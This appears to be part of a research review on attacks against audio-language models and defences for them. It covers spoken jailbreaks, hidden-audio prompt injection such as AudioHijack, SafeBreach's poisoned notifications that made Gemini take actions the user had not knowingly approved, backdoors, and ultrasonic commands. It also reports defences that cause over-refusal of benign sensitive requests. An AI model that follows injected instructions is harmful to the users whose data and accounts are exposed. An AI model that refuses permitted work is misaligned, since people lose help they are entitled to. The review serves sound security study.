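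But those 1,000 requests would not be typical of everyday use, because the harmless half of JailbreakBench deals with sensitive topics, such as a short story about a character who uses heroin. When Lin and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio, AdaShield raised refusals from 21.6% to 36% on harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, but only from 1.2% to 2.8% on a general test of audio understanding. The second increase would mean about 16 more refusals in 1,000 ordinary requests. A company that tested only ordinary requests would think the instruction added almost no refusals, while a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist writing about a burglary would keep getting refused.

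Safety instructions can also disrupt tasks unrelated to safety. When Jin and colleagues reminded Qwen2-Audio to be responsible, its word error rate rose from 7% to 33%, apparently because it refused to transcribe some ordinary recordings. This may be partly because researchers borrow these instructions from other fields. *JALMBench* (2025), a benchmark of audio jailbreaks, adapted instructions written for models that process images by replacing words such as "image" with "audio".

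### Threats outside the tests

Luo and colleagues describe defences for audio-language models as limited and reactive. The experiments on ALMGuard, SARSteer and SPIRIT all measured whether a model gave harmful answers. None tested a third party's instructions in a podcast, an ultrasonic command, a cloned voice or a model with a backdoor. The ten-model comparison also left out over-the-air attacks, multi-turn conversations, full-duplex models and commercial products.

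There is little reason to expect that a defence that encourages refusal will stop prompt injection, because the injected instruction can be a normal request, such as sending an email or reading a calendar. Such a defence could even help an attacker who wants to cause an outage. Chen and colleagues used altered recordings to make models refuse harmless requests, and recordings may need less alteration if the model already leans towards refusing.

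Of these general defences, only ALMGuard was tested against an attack redesigned to overcome it. Researchers have also tested a few specialised defences this way, and the noise-based training for a full-duplex model held up better than the detector for AudioHijack or the use of voice anonymization against speaker-activated backdoors. The attacks used to test SARSteer, SPIRIT and VoiceShield were not adapted to the defence, so developers should treat those results as the best case.

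## Why these risks have had little study

Two surveys from 2026 make it possible to count the work on each threat. Research on both attacks and defences concentrates on jailbreaks, and research on defences does so more heavily. Researchers have tested spoken jailbreaks many times but some other threats only once or twice, and any explanation of the neglect has to account for that difference.

### Counting the work on each threat

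Luo and colleagues list 67 benchmarks for audio-language models and mark what each one measures. Most measure ability, such as understanding music or following a long recording. They mark only 18 as measuring safety, privacy or authentication (checking who is speaking or whether a recording is genuine). Of these, 14 measure safety, six privacy and four authentication, with some measuring more than one. They mark 27 as measuring robustness, but mostly to ordinary problems such as background noise.

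At least five of the 14 safety benchmarks mainly test jailbreaks. The table has no column for backdoors, prompt injection or over-the-air attacks, so it can't show how many benchmarks cover them. For example, Lin and colleagues' work on acoustic triggers has marks for safety and robustness, but none that identifies it as work on backdoors.

Some of the marks are also debatable. The benchmark that tests whether models can tell where a recording was made is marked by Luo and colleagues as fairness, not privacy. They mark ISA-Bench as safety, although they describe it as a test of how models cope with reworded instructions. Changing both marks would bring the counts to 13 for safety and seven for privacy. The list also ends in June 2026, before the September study of interrupted refusals and the speaker-activated backdoor that Zorz reported in October.

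Wang and colleagues surveyed voice agents that run at least partly on local devices. They divide attacks into 20 kinds and cite examples of each. The table groups these kinds by the part of the system under attack.

| Part of the system | Kinds of attack | Studies cited | What the researchers find lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing the sound | 4 | 12 | Consistent tests across rooms and devices |
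| Speaker and authority | 3 | 5 | Joint tests of speaker, addressee, authority and action |
| Reasoning and memory | 3 | 11 | Tests of memory attacks on audio agents |
| Tools and actions | 3 | 9 | Attacks that start with speech and end in an action |
| Link between device and cloud | 4 | 13 | Evidence from deployed audio agents |
| Training, adaptation and compression | 3 | 9 | Tests of the complete agent after these changes |

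The link between device and cloud has the most studies in this count, but most of the 13 concern other kinds of software, so Wang and colleagues conclude that it is one of the less developed parts. Similarly, only one of the nine studies of tools and actions, Aegis, tests voice agents. The researchers also chose examples rather than listing everything published, so small differences between the rows mean little.

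Their list of gaps includes several problems that arise only once a product is in use. An assistant in a shared car might store one passenger's remark and act on it weeks later for someone else. If the connection drops, a device might switch to a local model with weaker rules. Nearly all the security tests use speech, although engineers have already adapted an audio-language model to diagnose faults in coal-mine equipment.

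Luo and colleagues emphasise different gaps. They want a safety leaderboard that covers everything from privacy to backdoors, and safety training that accounts for how a request sounds. They call research on attacks mature, but their section on backdoor attacks describes only one study.

### How well *JALMBench* covers jailbreaks

The largest jailbreak benchmark described here is *JALMBench*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It contains 245,355 recordings, more than 1,000 hours of sound. The researchers used it to compare eight attacks on ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without a defence, the attacks' average success rates ranged from 22% to 96%.

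The recordings are less varied than a reader might expect from their number. All of them come from 246 harmful requests, and about 147,600 (60%) are randomly edited versions made for Hughes and colleagues' Best-of-N attack, which here uses 600 versions of each request.

The benchmark's labels also overstate how much it tests changes to sound. The researchers class AdvWave, the most successful attack, as originating in audio, but they used its black-box version, in which a language model rewords the request over 30 rounds.

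Plain harmful requests succeeded 21.5% of the time when spoken and 17.0% when typed. One model accounts for most of this difference. Llama-Omni gave harmful answers to 58.9% of spoken requests and 9.6% of typed ones, which by itself adds

(58.9 − 9.6) ÷ 12 ≈ 4.1

percentage points to the gap between the averages for the 12 models. The result is therefore weak evidence that speech is generally more dangerous than text.

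The researchers recommend audio tokens, partly because GLM-4-Voice, which uses them, was about equally safe with typed and spoken requests. But Qwen2-Audio, which uses continuous features, was also about equally safe with both, and SpeechGPT, which uses tokens, gave harmful answers much more often to typed requests than to spoken ones.

*JALMBench* doesn't cover backdoors, leaks of private information, audio played through loudspeakers, or instructions hidden in someone else's recording. It also leaves multi-turn conversations, emotional voices and compressed models for later work.

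### Is sound too hard to filter?

Luo and colleagues argue that the nature of sound makes defences harder to develop. A text filter can check a limited set of tokens with little computation, and each token has a recognisable meaning. A waveform can vary by amounts too small for people to hear, so it is difficult to separate safe recordings from unsafe ones without damaging useful ones.

Sound is also harder for people to inspect than text. Strange characters or a suspicious sentence can give away an attack in text, but human hearing is too limited to provide the same warning, according to Eugene Bagdasarian, who led the 2023 experiments on PandaGPT (under the spelling Bagdasaryan). He makes this point in AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), a reprint of an *IEEE Spectrum* article.

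This helps explain why defences are weak, but not why some attacks have been studied so little. An attacker with a model's weights benefits from being able to change a waveform gradually. Images can also be changed gradually, and Luo and colleagues say that researchers adapted existing attacks from computer vision to audio.

### Jailbreaks are easy to score

To test a spoken jailbreak, researchers need a list of harmful requests, a speech synthesiser and a way to judge the answers. *JALMBench* took its requests from four existing collections and used GPT-4o to rate each answer from 1 to 5. Human reviewers checked 180 of the ratings and agreed with nearly all of them.

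The other threats take more preparation to study. To test prompt injection, researchers need a realistic user request and, if the attack is meant to make the model take an action, working tools and a record of what the tools did. To test privacy risks, they need recordings of people and correct facts about those people to check the model's answers against. To study a backdoor, they have to train the model themselves.

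This explanation fits the distribution of research better than the difficulty of filtering does. The causation may also run the other way, since researchers build benchmarks for problems that already interest them. *JALMBench* attributes the lack of a common test to inconsistent code and the cost of synthetic speech. Those obstacles can't have been decisive for jailbreaks, because Luo and colleagues date three jailbreak benchmarks to May 2025 alone.

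### Working on open models

Of the 63 models that Luo and colleagues list, 27 have 7 billion parameters, the most common size. At two bytes per parameter, a model of this size takes up about 14 gigabytes, so a university laboratory can run it on a single graphics card. Companies don't release the weights of their leading voice products, so researchers who need to compute a perturbation or plant a backdoor have to use open models.

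Meng Chen, who led the AudioHijack study, told *IEEE Spectrum* that closed models are much harder to attack because little about their design is public. He added that these models often contain open components, such as audio encoders, and that his team is investigating whether attackers could target those.

Many neglected experiments don't require access to a model's weights. Researchers can speak to a commercial assistant while a podcast plays, ask it about a bystander or play it a cloned voice. Liu, Li and colleagues didn't need access to the Doubao phone's model to make the phone follow hidden speech. Closed weights help explain why white-box research uses open models, but not why researchers seldom test commercial products in these ways.

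### Slow experiments and separate specialities

A physical experiment takes much longer than sending files to a model. Playing the *JALMBench* recordings through a loudspeaker once would take about six weeks without a break, and repeating the test in another room would take six more. This may be why the over-the-air tests of audio-language models have been so small. Sadasivan and colleagues' second attack, for example, used 25 clips.

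Recording people also takes extra work. Six doctoral students read requests aloud for *JALMBench*, and the researchers had to submit the plan for ethical review. On average, these recordings succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with about 22% for three speech synthesisers. Synthetic speech therefore seems adequate for plain requests, but the result doesn't show that it can replace people in experiments on emotion or voice recognition.

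Testing attacks on physical devices is slow, but researchers have done it. Zhang, Yan and colleagues tested ultrasonic commands on 16 devices in 2017, and Ning and colleagues tested 12 devices in 2025. Both teams mainly studied microphones and older voice assistants, which suggests that researchers with the equipment for these tests often work separately from those who study language-model safety.

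Wang and colleagues' comparison of eight earlier surveys supports this. They credit only two with fully covering both audio-language models and attacks on sound, and only one of those with fully covering tools as well. AudioHijack shows what combining the specialities can produce. Its researchers combined their earlier technique for disguising changes to audio as natural echo with a method for controlling a language model's attention. But this is one example, and a comparison of surveys is only indirect evidence about which researchers work together.

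### Few real incidents on record

Documented cases of criminals using sound to attack an audio-language model are hard to find. Doug Szajda, a computer scientist at the University of Richmond, says attempts to trick commercial voice systems are mainly demonstrations that an attack is possible. Loynds (2026) reports in *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* that most known attacks on Alexa devices need physical access or rely on flaws that Amazon has fixed.

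Incident databases can make a demonstration look like a crime. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that collects reports of harm from AI. In its entry *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an AI-generated explanation classifies the AudioHijack experiments as an incident involving direct harm but identifies no victim. Someone who counted incidents without reading the entries would mistake this laboratory result for an attack on the public.

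No victims are known, but some attacks may have gone unrecognized. If an assistant emailed someone's calendar to a stranger after playing an altered podcast, the calendar's owner might blame a stolen password. An investigator would need the original recording, and the assistant's operator may not have kept it.

A shortage of incidents doesn't explain why researchers have favored jailbreaks over other risks, because *JALMBench* and similar benchmarks appeared without a record of people harmed by spoken jailbreaks. The shortage may still make companies less willing to pay for research.

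### What companies did after disclosures

Chen and colleagues reported their findings to Microsoft and Mistral AI and supplied working examples. Mistral did not respond to *IEEE Spectrum*. Microsoft thanked the researchers but described the study as testing "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It also pointed to safeguards developers can add.

Such safeguards can help, but in its statement Microsoft gave no evidence that they stop these attacks and announced no change to the model. In *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*, Christian took the statement as a reason to hesitate before connecting important information to Microsoft's voice models.

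In another case, the security company SafeBreach found that text in phone notifications could trick Gemini's voice assistant into taking actions the user hadn't knowingly approved. According to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒* (2026), SafeBreach reported the problem to Google in August 2025, and Google reduced the risk by mid-November with better content classifiers. The problem became public in June 2026.

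These cases are too few to show how companies usually respond. They also differ in what the company had to fix, since a classifier can inspect the text of a notification, whereas AudioHijack's changes are in the sound.

### Is "underexplored" just a phrase for abstracts?

Authors have an incentive to call their subject neglected, and they can usually make that true by defining it narrowly. Chen and colleagues describe auditory prompt injection as underexplored and cite one earlier study. Wang and colleagues cite another, published in November 2025, in which Hou and colleagues found that the success of injected audio depends on the model and on where the injection occurs.

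*JALMBench* likewise states that no earlier work had proposed defences specifically against jailbreaks of audio-language models. That may have been true when the benchmark first appeared in May 2025, but by the time of the ICLR version, other researchers had described such defences, including ALMGuard, SARSteer and SPIRIT.

Survey writers have the same incentive. Wang and colleagues chose the six columns in their comparison of surveys, and only their own survey has full marks in all six.

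Readers are therefore right to discount the word. The counts are better evidence of neglect because they don't depend on how researchers describe their own papers, but they are incomplete. Luo and colleagues' table has no count for prompt injection.

### Are these old attacks with new names?

*Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, a June 2025 survey, lists 25 adversarial attacks. Sixteen target speech recognisers and three target multimodal language models. Two of those three involve video, leaving one attack on a chat model that takes audio.

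Someone who searches only for papers on audio-language models will miss most of this earlier work. Old results on ultrasonic commands, for example, should largely carry over to newer models. Some newer work also reuses older techniques, as AudioHijack does with echo. Counting only recent studies therefore understates how much research exists in these areas.

Chen and colleagues argue that their attack is a separate problem from attacks on speech recognisers, and their experiments support this. Recordings computed for one pair of requests often failed on others, a difficulty that doesn't arise when a recogniser transcribes whatever it receives. Older research on recognisers also can't show whether an interruption will weaken a refusal or whether an agent will send an email, because recognisers don't refuse requests or send emails.

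### Would attackers just use text?

An attacker who can send a message may have little reason to alter a recording. The SafeBreach attack needed only a notification sent through a service such as WhatsApp, with no audio engineering. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that Slack could also be used. AudioHijack, by contrast, took about half an hour of computing for a one-minute clip. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues also found that models followed hidden tool requests much more often in typed documents than in spoken ones.

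This is a good reason for a company with a limited budget to secure its text inputs first, but a weaker reason to ignore voice, partly because a voice interface can make an attack through text harder to notice. In one version of the SafeBreach attack, the real question was inside a link, which Gemini did not read aloud. The user heard something harmless and said "yes", which Gemini could treat as permission for the hidden action.

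Attackers also can't always use text. Someone who phones a company's voice agent can only speak or play sounds to it, and a stranger in a café may not know the phone owner's number. Chen told *IEEE Spectrum* that his team has injected altered audio into live voice chats in more recent, still unpublished experiments.
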